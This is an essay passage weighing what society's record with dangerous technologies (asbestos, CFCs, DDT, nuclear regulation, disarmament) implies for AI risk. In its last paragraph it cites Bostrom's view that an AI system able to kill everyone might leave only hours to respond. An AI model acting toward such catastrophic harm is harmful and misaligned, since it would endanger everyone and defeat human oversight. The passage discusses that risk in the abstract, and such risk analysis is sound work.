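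Some dangerous technologies may be missing from the record because people stopped using them. Nielsen mentions asbestos, CFCs and the insecticide DDT, and thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. A list of the technologies we still rely on would leave these out and so look safer. These examples are still good evidence that societies can restrict a harmful technology.

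Precautions can also do harm. Other readers of the same post blamed excessive regulation for limiting the use of nuclear power, although one thought the economics of electricity markets mattered more. If regulation did keep coal plants running, some of the precautions against nuclear accidents may have caused more deaths than they prevented. A good record therefore supports the precautions that clearly reduced the danger, but not every rule in force at the time.

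Timing is a bigger problem. Bostrom points out that decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. He warns that a new technology might leave only days or hours to respond once a threat becomes clear. People could write electrical codes after the first deaths, but precautions against an AI system that could kill everyone would have to work before its first accident.
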